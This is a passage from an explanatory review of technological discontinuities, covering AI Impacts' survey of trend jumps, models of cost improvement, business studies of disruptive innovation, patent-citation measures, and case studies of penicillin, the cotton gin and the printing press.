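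Running totals grow more smoothly than yearly figures. Lafond and colleagues found that the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.256 for primary aluminum production but only 0.040 for the total amount ever produced. A new factory can double a year's production while adding little to the running total. For the same reason, a jump in the newest equipment can be hard to see in measures of everything in use, such as the combined capacity of the cables under the Atlantic.

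The studies also sampled different things. Farmer and Lafond followed costs, many of them for chemicals, whereas AI Impacts mostly studied performance records that looked likely to jump. The smooth costs in Farmer and Lafond's data therefore don't rule out frequent jumps in the AI Impacts sample.

A technology can also get ten years ahead of its trend without a large step. For a typical technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, with volatility about equal to drift, the shocks accumulated over 20 years have a standard deviation of about six years of progress. Even if forecasters knew the true drift, about 1 in 20 such technologies would be at least ten years ahead of forecast by then, and hardly any of those would have made a ten-year jump.

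### Estimating rare large steps from common small ones

The economic value of innovations has a much heavier tail than yearly cost changes seem to have. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* describes a study of new drugs whose returns fit a power law with α of about 2/3. With that α, returns ten times as large are only about 4.6 times rarer, and the distribution has no finite average. A few blockbuster drugs can therefore determine the average return in any sample. But economic value can jump without a jump in performance, since a slightly better drug may win most of a large market.

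AI Impacts' counts imply an even heavier tail. Of its 88 discontinuities equal to at least ten years of progress, 39 were equal to at least 100 years, so raising the threshold tenfold reduced the count by a factor of only about 2.3. If sizes followed a power law, α would be about 0.35. AI Impacts searched for dramatic examples, and old records have gaps. Both favor very large jumps, so they probably explain part of the heavy tail.

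Small steps may also follow a different pattern from large ones. The largest patent royalties fit a power law with α below 1, but smaller royalties depart noticeably from it. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* calls the shape of the extreme tail a delicate statistical problem, because it depends on a handful of cases. The same problem could affect technological jumps. The shocks in aluminum prices come from ordinary changes in production and markets, whereas nuclear weapons used a new source of energy. There is no particular reason to expect a curve fitted to changes like the price shocks to predict jumps like nuclear weapons.

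## What distinguishes trends that jump from trends that do not

AI Impacts compared the 38 trends in its survey by subject, date and shape, and found some large differences in how often they jumped. These differences could help a forecaster judge whether a particular trend is more likely to jump than an average one. But Grace offers them only as first observations, and anyone who searches 38 trends for patterns will find some that are due to chance.

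### Which measures jumped most

Besides separating features from performance and value proxies, AI Impacts sorted its measures by what they describe. Technical measures describe physical quantities, such as the highest temperature at which a material superconducts. Product measures describe individual things that people use, such as ships. A few others describe whole industries (total books produced) or society at large (deaths from syphilis). The table combines both groupings and counts doubtful jumps as well as robust ones.

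| Class of measure | Example | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Discontinuities per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | Height of the tallest structure | 16 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature | Light intensity | 8 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Product performance proxy | Cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All others | Total books produced | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |

Trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Trends in the size of objects jumped most often, with nine trends for ships, bridges and other structures accounting for 51 of the 88 discontinuities, an average of 5.7 each.

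Overlapping measures explain part of this gap, since one tall tower can count in four trends. If each event counts only once, product features have 48 events, or 3 per trend, and the others have 15, which is still 0.7 per trend. Thirteen of the 48 are British warships that would not be ahead of trend if warship sizes followed a hyperbola. Without them, product features have 2.2 events per trend.

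Poor data explain less of the gap between product features and other measures. Even if the seven trends with hardly any usable data were all among the 22 other measures, leaving them out would raise the average for those measures only from 0.7 to 1.0. The gap also remains under the strictest standard. Ten of the 16 product features had a large robust discontinuity, compared with two of the 22 other measures (the power of explosives and the temperature of superconductors).

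Selection bias is harder to rule out. Grace points out that two kinds of trend could jump equally often even if outsiders notice the jumps more easily in one of them. Anyone can see that a building is unusually tall, so the survey may over-represent buildings that jumped.

Trends that changed shape were also more likely to jump. Ten trends were treated as linear at some dates and exponential at others, and all ten had discontinuities. Trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. But this pattern may be circular, because a jump can change the apparent shape of a trend, and an irregular trend is hard to extrapolate.

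Of the 88 discontinuities, 65 date from after 1800, when data are better. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900 came by 1960, but this is only weak evidence of a decline. If such events were equally likely in each half of that period, seven or more would fall in the first half about 9% of the time. Several records, such as official airspeed, also stopped rising in the 1970s.

### Whether effort makes progress smooth

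Effort could explain why some measures jump more than others. If many people are paid to improve a measure, they will already have found the easy gains, so the next improvement should be small. They are also likely to notice a promising method early and invest in it before it overtakes the old one, so the new method should first break the record by a narrow margin. A measure that few people care about can stay far below what is possible until somebody has a reason to improve it.

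AI Impacts had earlier made a similar judgement, that jumps of more than about ten years' progress seemed rare on "natural and desirable metrics". The survey gives this some support. The 24 product and technical features averaged 3.4 discontinuities per trend, while the six product performance proxies, which are closer to what people want, had only two in total, both moderate. Shipping companies competed hard for the fastest Atlantic crossing, and their liners improved smoothly.

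The telegraph cables don't fit this argument well. The researchers guessed how much effort went into each of the three Atlantic speed records, on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave both cables a 4, although each was a jump of more than 1,000 years. One possible reply is that earlier effort had gone into faster ships, so it had not used up the easy gains in telegraphy. But this would make the argument less useful for forecasting, because a forecaster would have to know which method will succeed before judging how much effort it has received.

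Performance proxies might also look smoother for other reasons. They combine several qualities, so a jump in one quality has less effect on the total, and they are harder to measure. A proper test would compare spending on improving each measure with the size of its jumps. The researchers' guesses about effort cover only the Atlantic records, and in 2020 Grace still listed the question as open.

### One bottleneck or many

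The structure of a technology may matter as well as the effort behind it. McNerney and his co-authors modelled a technology as a set of parts, each with its own cost. Changing one part also changes the costs of the parts that depend on it. In each attempt, an inventor picks a part at random and draws new random costs for that part and its dependents. The inventor keeps the new version only if their total cost falls.

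Large clusters are hard to improve because each attempt changes the cost of every part in the cluster and succeeds only if the total falls. Suppose each new cost is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a fixed maximum, and every part currently costs a tenth of that maximum. An attempt on a single independent part succeeds 1 time in 10, compared with 1 time in 50 for a cluster of two and about 1 time in 940 for a cluster of four.

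After many attempts, the cost of the whole technology falls as a power law:

*cost ∝ attempts^(−1 / (γD))*

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve individual parts, and D is the design complexity. If all clusters are the same size, D equals that size. Otherwise, each part improves mainly through the smallest cluster that includes it, and D is the size of that cluster for the part that improves most slowly. When γD is 3, each doubling of the number of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a common figure in real industries.

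The model produces steady or jumpy progress depending on how many parts tie for slowest to improve. In one simulated design with seven parts, four tied for slowest, their improvements averaged out, and the total cost fell fairly steadily. In another, one part could improve only through a cluster of four, while the rest could improve through smaller clusters. That part gradually came to account for most of the cost, so the total barely moved until a rare successful attempt cut it sharply. Under the cost assumption above, a success leaves each of the four parts with, on average, a fifth of the cluster's old total, so the dominant part becomes about 80% cheaper. The other three become more expensive, but they soon improve again through their smaller clusters.

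In the model, even a machine with hundreds of parts improves in steps if one part is much harder to improve than the rest, so having many parts doesn't guarantee smooth progress. Explosives and superconductors fit the idea of a single bottleneck, because their records depend almost entirely on one material. Grace suspected that having more parts might make progress smoother, and suggested that fuel's energy density could be jumpier than engine power, which could be jumpier than car speed. But the survey's trends in basic physics were not especially jumpy as a group.

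In the model, inventors learn nothing from failed attempts. The links between parts also never change, so the model can't represent a telegraph cable replacing a ship. It measures progress in attempts rather than years. McNerney and his co-authors proposed testing the model by predicting a product's rate of improvement and comparing it with the actual rate. The prediction would come from the charts engineers use to show which parts of a product affect which others. This is difficult because γ is hard to measure separately, and because a chart of whole systems, such as a car's fuel system, gives a different D from a chart of individual components.

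### New principles, sudden spending and borrowed methods

While reading the histories of his 50 technologies, Sempere collected accounts of how jumps happen. Some jumps came from a physical or chemical shortcut. The de Laval nozzle raised the efficiency of rockets from 2% to 64%, and two new processes made aluminium much cheaper. Other jumps came from heavy wartime spending, as with radar, or from unusually careful work, as with the Wright brothers, who tested 200 wing designs in a wind tunnel and corrected errors in earlier calculations of drag and lift.

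Mechanization could have a similar effect. A glass-bottle machine introduced in 1905 made 17,280 bottles in 24 hours, while a crew of six made 2,880 in a day by hand. The cost of 144 bottles fell from $1.80 to between 10 and 12 cents. If handmade bottles had been getting 2% cheaper each year, a 15-fold drop would equal about 135 years of progress at that rate.

Sempere also suggested that a method can jump when people apply it to an easier problem. His example was movable type, which was expensive for printing Chinese because it could require more than 200,000 pieces of type, while the Latin alphabet needs far fewer characters. A commenter replied that European printers had almost certainly had no contact with Chinese ones, and that Gutenberg's way of mass-producing type had no Chinese precedent. Sempere then marked his explanation as probably wrong. The mechanism is still plausible, but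 this example doesn't support it.

AI Impacts scored each discontinuity from 0 to 5 for how fundamentally new its approach was, which gives a rough check on the importance of new principles. Among the ten events behind the large robust discontinuities, the first telegraph cable and nuclear weapons scored 5, the 1919 flight and the R-7 missile scored 4, YBa2Cu3O7 scored 2, and the other five scored 1 or 1.5. So about half of these jumps needed hardly any new principle.

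New approaches are nevertheless overrepresented among the large robust discontinuities. Six of the survey's 63 events scored 4 or more for newness, and four of those six caused large robust discontinuities, compared with six of the other 57. The researchers knew how large the jumps were when they scored the events, which may have influenced the scores. The scores also cover only advances that caused jumps. Transistors and optical fiber were fundamentally new but left their trends smooth, so the chance that a new principle will cause a jump must be well below four in six.

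### What usually surrounds a major advance

Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes four patterns that he noticed while working on the AI Impacts survey. He did not test them statistically, and he estimated a roughly 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong.

Korzekwa's first pattern is that the earliest version of a technology almost always has little practical use. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication. According to Korzekwa, this is because inventors reach a milestone most easily by improving the one or two qualities it requires and sacrificing the rest. For instance, builders could get a bomber across the ocean by giving up its ability to carry bombs.

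This trade-off may help explain why features jump more than performance proxies. A builder can push one quality far beyond its trend by sacrificing others, but a measure of overall performance also includes the losses in the others. Nuclear weapons are Korzekwa's clearest exception. The Manhattan Project had scarce materials and needed a usable weapon quickly, so its engineers solved many practical problems before testing anything.

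Korzekwa also finds that progress often speeds up after a major advance. Sailing ships took roughly 300 years to double their speed across the Atlantic, steamships took about 50, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. By 1960, some nuclear weapons released 1,000 times as much energy per unit of weight as the first one. He names computer hardware as an obvious counterexample.

Third, progress also tends to be fast before a major advance, which makes the advance a smaller discontinuity than its fame suggests. Even nuclear weapons came a few years after a notable improvement in conventional explosives. Korzekwa considers this pattern less robust and thinks it may just reflect the general acceleration of technology between 1700 and about 1950.

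His patterns do not cover most of the jumps in object size. He excludes many record ships and structures because they were built mainly when somebody had the means and the desire. In the online discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant concluded that building height "really didn't track underlying tech at all". The participant expected more valuable capabilities to stay closer to the technical limit, but noted that penicillin went undeveloped for a decade despite its value.

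### Whether people saw the jumps coming

AI Impacts set out to record whether people at the time had expected each jump, but the spreadsheet columns for evidence of anticipation, clear reasons to anticipate a jump, and how many years ahead major governments expected it appear to be empty. A related column records whether the researchers, or whoever suggested the case, had expected a discontinuity. It is marked "yes" for only five events: the printing press, Eli Whitney's cotton gin, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, nuclear weapons and YBa2Cu3O7. These expectations were formed long after the events, so they reflect how famous the events are now rather than how predictable they were.

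Korzekwa found a fourth, more informative pattern: experts usually disagreed about which methods would work until the advance happened. The engineers of the first transatlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel through very long cables, which eventually led to the cable's failure. Some Manhattan Project scientists expected the bomb not to work. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser believed in the design that won. The teams trying to fly the Atlantic, however, seem to have had no major disagreements.

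In most of these cases, the experts did agree on the outline of the problem and knew roughly what they didn't know. A lack of consensus is therefore a poor reason to rule out a jump soon. It isn't evidence that a jump is coming either, because experts also disagree about methods that never work, and Korzekwa looked only at successes.

### Adjusting a forecast

A forecaster could start from the average rate of about 0.1% a year for large robust discontinuities and adjust it for the kind of measure. In the survey, product features were about seven times as likely as other measures to have had one. If that ratio holds more widely, the average splits into about 0.2% a year for product features and 0.03% for other measures, or about 2% and 0.3% over a decade. This split assumes that the two groups' records are of similar length, but the records differ greatly in length, and selection may have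 inflated the ratio, so an adjustment half as large would be just as defensible.

Facts about the particular technology could justify a bigger change in the estimated chance of a jump. The most useful is probably the gap between the current record and what known methods already allow, which engineers can often estimate, as they could for iron ships in the 1850s. It may also help to know whether one part is holding back the rest, and whether a faster-improving method is close to meeting a minimum requirement, as aircraft were before 1919. Nobody has yet checked how well these signs would have predicted jumps in a set of trends chosen without knowing the outcome.

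## Technological discontinuities in studies of firms and innovation

Business researchers were writing about "technological discontinuities" nearly thirty years before AI Impacts, but they use the term for a change that replaces the technical basis of an industry and often disrupts its firms' competitive positions, whether or not any measure moves far ahead of trend. For example, Macher and Richman (2004), in *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation*, define discontinuous innovation partly by its effect on established firms' ability to adapt.

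An industry's leading firms can lose their places without any jump in performance. *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) reports that this happened completely when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and again at the next change of device. The cost of computing fell fairly smoothly throughout. Performance can also jump without making existing skills obsolete. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of trend, but other shipbuilders' skills remained useful.

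### Breaks that build on skills and breaks that destroy them

Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson published the best-known study of technological discontinuities in firms in 1986. They defined a discontinuity as an advance so significant that "no increase in scale, efficiency, or design can make older technologies competitive". They followed cement makers, airlines and minicomputer makers from the beginning of each industry to 1980. For each industry, they tracked one measure of the best equipment: the daily output of a cement kiln, the yearly seat-miles of an airliner or the speed of a minicomputer's processor. They looked for years in which this measure improved far more than usual. Because they compared these improvements with other improvements rather than with an extrapolated trend, they did not measure how many years of progress each discontinuity represented.

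They then divided the breaks by their effect on firms. A competence-enhancing break builds on what firms already know, while a competence-destroying break requires new skills and knowledge. Existing firms tended to introduce the competence-enhancing breaks, and new firms the competence-destroying ones. Competence-destroying breaks also left the industry more turbulent. The evidence for this contrast is thin because it comes only from cement and minicomputers. The airlines had no competence-destroying breaks, according to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*.

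Anderson and Tushman (1990), in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, studied what happens after a technological break in the cement (1888–1980), glass (1893–1980) and minicomputer (1958–1982) industries. They describe a cycle in which a break begins an "era of ferment", when rival designs compete until one becomes the standard, or dominant design. Firms then make small improvements to it until the next break. Where patents were not a significant factor, a single standard generally emerged, and sales always peaked after it emerged. The original version of the breakthrough never became the standard, and the standard always performed below the best available at the time.

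Most of the technical progress in the three industries came during the eras of ferment. This is similar to Korzekwa's observation that progress often speeds up after a major advance. But an era of ferment can last for years and contain many ordinary improvements, so most of the progress may not have come in jumps.

Later studies found that the effect on firms depends on more than the technology. Rothaermel and Hill examined four industries over 26 years, all of which went through competence-destroying breaks. They expected established firms to suffer if a newcomer could buy everything else it needed to sell the new product, and to benefit if they owned something that was hard to copy. The results broadly matched these expectations. Electronic calculators needed no servicing, and ordinary office equipment shops could sell them, so makers of electromechanical calculators had nothing to offer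 the newcomers. Established drug companies, by contrast, had assets that biotechnology firms needed, and formed alliances with them.

Even small technical changes can displace leading firms. *Radical Innovation* (Utterback 1993) describes a study by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark of every firm that made equipment for aligning patterns on semiconductor chips. The equipment went through five generations, which differed in how the parts fitted together. No firm that led one generation was prominent in the next.

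Improvement that these researchers call incremental can be extremely fast. Utterback quotes two research managers, Ralph Gomory and Roland Schmitt, who list the growth of computer memory from one bit per chip to a million in twenty years as an example of incremental progress. That is a doubling every year. So a forecaster who reads in this literature that an industry changed "incrementally" can't assume that its performance changed slowly.

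### Paradigms and S-curves

In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi offered an explanation for why technologies alternate between steady improvement and upheaval. He argued that engineers in a field usually share a technological paradigm, a common view of which problems matter and how to solve them. Improvements within a paradigm follow a fairly regular path, or trajectory. For about thirty years, for instance, makers of magnetic disks competed to increase areal density, the amount of data stored on a given area. A new paradigm makes much of the old knowledge less useful and starts another trajectory.

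Sood and colleagues used this idea to predict the size and timing of steps in their 25 technologies. Engineers who share a goal should make frequent small improvements, while scattered efforts should produce rarer, larger ones. The data were consistent with this. Technologies with many past steps tended to have smaller steps and shorter waits between them, while those with long past waits continued to have large steps. However, the researchers did not directly measure whether engineers shared a paradigm.

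Richard Foster, a management consultant, drew attention to the limits of each technology. In his S-curve, performance improves slowly at first, then rapidly, and levels off as the technology nears its limit. Foster plotted performance against the effort that firms had put in, so the shape over time also depends on how fast effort grows. If time is used instead, a common formula is

*performance = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))*

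Here *L* is the limit, *r* sets the pace and *t₀* is the date at which performance reaches half the limit. The yearly growth rate at any moment is

*growth = r × (1 − performance / L)*

If *r* is 20% a year, a technology at a tenth of its limit improves by 18% a year, and one at nine tenths of its limit improves by 2%. A successor that is 30% better represents about a year and a half of progress at the faster rate and 13 years at the slower one. Thirteen years is enough for a moderate discontinuity if little time has passed since the last record. A modest improvement can therefore produce a discontinuity when the old technology has levelled off, provided the researcher measures the trend from the slow period only.

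Foster thought the levelling-off might be an innate feature of technologies. Others have blamed limits of scale and complexity, or a shortage of untried combinations of existing ideas. But the S-curve itself is doubtful. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested it on 14 technologies in four markets, including computer printers and display monitors, and the data did not fit a single S-curve. Performance stayed flat for long periods and then rose sharply, a pattern they later built into their Step and Wait model. The S-curve also implies that a new technology starts out performing worse than the old one and overtakes it once, but the paths of rival technologies sometimes crossed more than once or not at all.

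Sood and Tellis also complained that some of the earlier support for the theory was circular. If an analyst decides that a new technology has begun whenever a new S-curve appears in the data, no data can contradict the theory. The same problem would affect any forecast that an existing technology is about to level off, because any later improvement could be counted as a new technology.

### New technologies that begin as worse ones

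Bower and Christensen (1995) report in *Disruptive Technologies* that leading companies often miss technologies simpler than their own. IBM dominated the mainframe market but was years late in making minicomputers, which were much less advanced. Christensen found the clearest evidence in the disk drive industry. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he compared the 8-inch drives that minicomputers used in 1981 with the new 5.25-inch drives.

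| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to reach data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of one drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

The smaller drive was worse in every way that mattered to minicomputer makers. But desktop computer makers wanted something light and cheap, and their orders paid for further improvements. If capacity grows 50% a year, a drive that starts with 10 megabytes passes 60 after about four and a half years. By then it may take over the larger drive's market, even if the record for capacity never jumps.

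Established firms did much better with new recording heads and disks, even technically difficult ones, because these components improved drives for existing customers. Christensen called such improvements sustaining innovations. In his account, the technical difficulty of a change is a poor guide to whether the leading firms will survive it.

Small disk drives were behind on capacity, so they would probably set their first capacity record by a small margin. Aircraft were already fast enough but lacked the range to cross the Atlantic until 1919, so their first speed record for the crossing was a jump. The usual diagrams of disruption can't show this difference. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains that they reduce all of a product's qualities to one line labelled "performance".

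New technologies also need time to win customers. Utterback cites a study by Arnold Cooper and Dan Schendel in which new technologies typically began crude and expensive, then outsold the old ones within five to fourteen years. Sales of the old technology often kept growing for a few years after the new one appeared. Most of the threatened firms had worked on the new technology but kept putting more money into the old one.

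### Looking for breaks in patents

Researchers who can't measure performance directly can look for breaks in knowledge instead. Each patent cites earlier patents, and these citations form a network that shows roughly which inventions built on which. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, tried five ways of finding the most important breaks in such a network. They recommend this one:

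*score = persistence × paths / (1 + citations made + paths)*

Persistence measures how much of a patent's knowledge survives in later patents, including those that cite it only indirectly. "Paths" is the number of main lines of development that meet at the patent. The fraction is higher for a patent that joins more lines, but it adjusts for the number of patents cited, because a patent that cites many others will touch several lines by chance. For example, a patent that joins three paths and cites four earlier patents has its persistence multiplied by 3/8.

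Park and Magee first tested the formula on artificial networks of 600 to 30,000 patents. In each network they planted one patent that joined two unrelated fields and had a lasting influence. The formula ranked it among the top three in 96% to 99% of trials. This result is less impressive because, as they acknowledge, they gave the planted patent the features that the formula scores highly. A measure closer to Dosi's idea, based on gaps between old and new lines of important patents, did worst. The test was hardly fair to that measure, though, because the planted patent merged two lines of knowledge rather than replacing one.

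They then turned to 33,575 real patents on magnetic storage. In 1988 two groups of physicists discovered giant magnetoresistance (GMR), an effect that lets sensors detect much weaker magnetic fields. The groups' leaders later won the Nobel Prize. IBM used GMR in a disk drive in 1997, and the rest of the industry had adopted it by 1999. The recommended formula ranked the three key GMR patents 2nd, 5th and 11th. A simpler score, persistence multiplied by the number of direct citations received, did slightly better, ranking them 1st, 5th and 6th. The recommended formula also gave 12th place to a system for circulating air in a disk cabinet, so a high score is only a reason to look more closely.

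The GMR patents were a clear break in knowledge, but performance did not make a comparable jump. The older sensors had supported up to 3.3 gigabits per square inch, and the new ones supported more than 10. Areal density was already improving by about 35% a year, so a threefold gain equals only three or four years of progress. The rate of improvement rose in the mid-1990s, but the first GMR drive did not go on sale until 1997, so other advances may have begun the speed-up.

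Park and Magee go further, saying that nobody has shown a statistically reliable discontinuity in price or performance in any field. They argue that the dramatic examples in earlier business studies came from fast-moving fields with gaps in the data, where a large step between two data points is unsurprising. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, which followed a thousand years of slow progress in explosives.

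### Whether inventions are becoming less disruptive

Another measure asks whether later inventors still need an invention's predecessors. If a patent makes earlier work obsolete, later patents should cite it without citing what it built on. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith turned this idea into an index in 2017:

*index = (A − B) / (A + B + C)*

*A* is the number of later patents that cite only the invention, *B* the number that cite both the invention and its predecessors, and *C* the number that cite only the predecessors. The index runs from −1, for an invention that reinforces earlier work, to 1, for one that replaces it. If *A* is 6 and *B* and *C* are both 2, the index is 0.4.

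In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk applied the index to 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents. They found that average disruptiveness had fallen steeply in every broad field. For patents, it fell by about 80% or more between 1980 and 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed roughly constant while the total grew, but many readers took the falling average as evidence that radical invention was in decline.

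Critics argue that much of the decline comes from citations missing from the data. If a database lists no predecessors for an invention, *B* and *C* are both zero, and a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Such cases are more common among older works. Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder found that the patent data omitted citations to patents granted before 1976, which made patents from around 1980 look less dependent on earlier work. After they corrected this, the decline was much smaller. Park, Leahey and Funk have replied that a decline remains even after excluding works that cite nothing.

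Changes in citation habits can also lower the index. Suppose the invention in the example above is equally influential, but inventors cite older work more freely, so that *C* rises from 2 to 32. The index then falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The size of the decline is therefore still uncertain. Its meaning for jumps in performance is also uncertain, because the index doesn't measure how well anything works.

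### Using these studies for a base rate

None of these studies gives a rate comparable to AI Impacts' 0.1% a year. Rankings of patents always have a top entry, even in a field where nothing unusual has happened, so they can't show how common breaks are. The cement, glass and minicomputer histories could supply new trends to measure by AI Impacts' rules, but they add up to only about 200 years. At 0.1% a year, we would expect 0.2 large robust discontinuities in that time, so finding none would tell us very little.

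The patent methods could help with the narrower question of how often a fundamentally new approach causes a jump. AI Impacts' scores for newness can't be used for this, because they cover only advances that caused jumps. Park and Magee suggest applying their formula to many fields and then examining the highest-ranked patents. This would identify candidates without regard to performance, and researchers could then check how far each one moved its field ahead of trend. GMR is one such candidate, and it moved its field ahead by well under ten years.

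## Important inventions that left no jump in the measures

AI Impacts studied penicillin, Eli Whitney's cotton gin and the printing press because all three seemed likely to have caused large jumps, but it found no clear large jump from any of them. Grace's impression is that an invention's fame is loosely related to its chance of being a discontinuity, though nobody has checked this systematically.

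A measured property can jump without a jump in the effects on people, and the reverse can also happen. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size but never found enough passengers. Whether a technology shows a jump also depends on which property is measured. The first nuclear weapons were far ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but apparently not in energy per dollar.

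### Penicillin and syphilis

In the 1930s about one American in ten had syphilis, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Syphilis 100 years later*. Doctors first treated a patient with penicillin in 1941, and American companies were mass-producing it by 1944. As Grace explains in *Penicillin and syphilis* (2015), the drug could have been a jump by being far more effective than expected or far cheaper, or by abruptly raising life expectancy or reducing disease.

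AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) finds no discontinuity worth more than ten years of progress in American deaths from syphilis between 1916 and 2015. The largest departure from trend was a drop in about 1940, worth five years of progress. Penicillin can't explain that drop, because even in June 1942 there was only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten patients. The only other cause AI Impacts knows of is a national campaign of public education, blood tests and clinics, which the Surgeon General, Thomas Parran, launched in 1938. The researchers find the early decline strange and think they may have misunderstood something.

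Reported cases fell by around 80% in fifteen years, but the largest yearly change, in 1944, equaled only four years of progress at the earlier rate. This is weak evidence because the records begin in 1941, so the earlier rate is based on only three years.

Neither series measures how well the treatment worked. Syphilis usually kills many years after infection, so even a perfect cure for new infections would reduce deaths slowly. The number of cases also depends on people's behavior. According to Epocrates's summary of a 2026 study, Beheshti and colleagues estimate that there would have been 81% fewer syphilis cases between 1996 and 2008 without effective combinations of HIV drugs. Those drugs let people with HIV live longer and made sex seem less risky. Supply also matters, because fewer patients can get a drug when it is scarce, even if it works as well as before. In mid-2023, Nashville's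 health department began reserving injectable penicillin for pregnant women, as Sweeney (2024) reports in *Surge in syphilis cases leads some providers to ration penicillin*.

Comparing the treatments themselves gives a better idea of what changed. Most of the figures below come from a 1962 review by R. R. Willcox, which AI Impacts quotes. The last row assumes that every penicillin patient completed treatment and that nobody recovered without a full dose.

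| | Arsenic and bismuth | Penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| Length of treatment | About a year | About eight days |
| Patients who received a full dose | Perhaps only a quarter | Nearly all |
| Success rate after a full dose | Over 90% | 85% in early American results |
| Successes per 100 patients who started | About 23 | About 85 |

Penicillin was no more likely than the older drugs to cure a patient who completed treatment, but it may have cured nearly four times the share of patients who started it. The older drugs had serious toxic effects and required many injections, so most patients did not finish treatment. The fourfold figure is rough because it relies on an early American success rate that later fell to 60%, which would reduce the advantage to less than threefold. AI Impacts also did not check whether the studies defined success in the same way.

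The whole gain also did not come at once. An early penicillin course could involve sixty or more injections in just over a week, so patients had to stay in hospital. Outpatient treatment became practical only in 1945, when doctors began injecting penicillin in a mixture of oil and beeswax.

The total burden of treatment, including expense, suffering and lost time, would probably show penicillin's advantage best, but AI Impacts found no numbers for it. Syphilis treatment had also improved quickly before penicillin. The arsenic drug Salvarsan appeared in 1910 and replaced mercury, a treatment that often took years and had killed many patients. The researchers therefore guess, without much confidence, that penicillin was not a large discontinuity in the total burden of treating syphilis. They did not examine its effect on other infections.

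### The cotton gin

In the usual account, Whitney's 1793 cotton gin had enormous consequences. The Eli Whitney Museum's *The Cotton Gin and Its Legacies* describes a boom in cotton-growing that massively increased slavery in the American South, contributed to the expulsion of Native Americans from their land and helped cause the Civil War.

AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* (2020) estimates that the gin put the pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day only 10 to 25 years ahead of trend. Whitney claimed his machine could clean 1,250 pounds per person a day, but estimates for slightly later gins of the same kind are below 400. AI Impacts therefore used an improved version from two years later, which was 23 years ahead of trend. Whitney's original could have been at most 25 years ahead, or 13 if it accounted for half the progress since the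 previous record.

Gins were already improving quickly by then. Their rate of improvement seems to have risen from about 0.05% to 4% a year around 1747, though the data are sparse and often secondhand. A 2.5-fold improvement takes 23 years at 4% a year but about 1,800 years at 0.05%, which helps explain why two obscure earlier gins look like much larger jumps than Whitney's.

Measuring pounds per day also leaves out the cost of the machine, the danger to workers and the quality of the cotton. Whitney's gin damaged the fibers, but it could clean short-staple cotton, which was easier to grow and harder to separate from its seeds. Growers in some places adopted it quickly, while others still used foot-powered gins in the mid-1860s. The new gin was probably much better for some growers and no better for others.

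American cotton production was already growing fast when records began in 1790, and it continued on a similar path after 1793. Export figures from the 1780s also fit this path, though the figure for 1790 is oddly low. The historian Angela Lakwete, whose book *Inventing the Cotton Gin* supplied much of the data, also argues that the industry's history was continuous.

A smooth curve still can't show what would have happened without the gin. If growers had been running out of land suited to long-staple cotton, production might have levelled off without the gin, which would then have kept it growing. Lakwete's account counts somewhat against this, because most growers were already using foot gins on both kinds of cotton. *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South* notes that very few historians have seriously studied the gin itself, so its effect on production remains uncertain.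 In general, though, steady exponential growth may depend on a series of important inventions, none of which causes a visible jump on the graph.

### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg's press affected book production mainly by speeding up its growth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* (2020) gives doubling times of 104 years before the press and 43 years after it. At those rates, production went from roughly doubling every century to growing about fivefold. Over three centuries, the old rate would have multiplied production by about 7 and the new rate by about 125.

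The same data contain jumps of 180 years in 1500 and 138 years in 1550, but also jumps of 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, long before the printing press. Each figure covers the whole previous century, so AI Impacts warns that a jump of 100 years might not have been noticeable from one year to the next. Historians also had to estimate the early figures from surviving manuscripts, applying many corrections.

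Book prices are a more natural place to look for a jump, but the English record includes only 32 price quotes from before 1450. Prices seem to have dropped sharply around 1350, possibly because paper replaced parchment, and again after printing arrived. Printing counts as a discontinuity at any plausible rate of progress if the trend starts after the first drop, but it may only have continued a long fall in prices if the trend includes that drop.

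By one estimate, the printing press cut the labor cost of copying about 340-fold, but Dutch book prices fell only about fivefold between 1460 and 1550. Both figures can be right if the other costs of making a book stayed the same. For example, if copying had made up 80% of the price, a 340-fold cut in its cost would leave little more than the other 20%, so the price would fall about fivefold. AI Impacts would have preferred to measure pages produced per worker per hour, where a jump seems more likely, but it found no long series of such data.

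The larger effects of printing took generations. According to the historians Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten Van Zanden, cheaper books gave people more reason to learn to read. As more people learned, the number of buyers grew, and larger print runs made books cheaper still. Such a cycle could keep growth faster for a long time even if printing technology had improved in a single step.

The number of books is also an imperfect guide to their value. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* reports that average quality has fallen as AI has helped authors release more books. But the 200th-best new book in a category each month has improved, because there are more books to choose from. Readers of the very best books have gained little, if anything.

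### How performance and effects come apart

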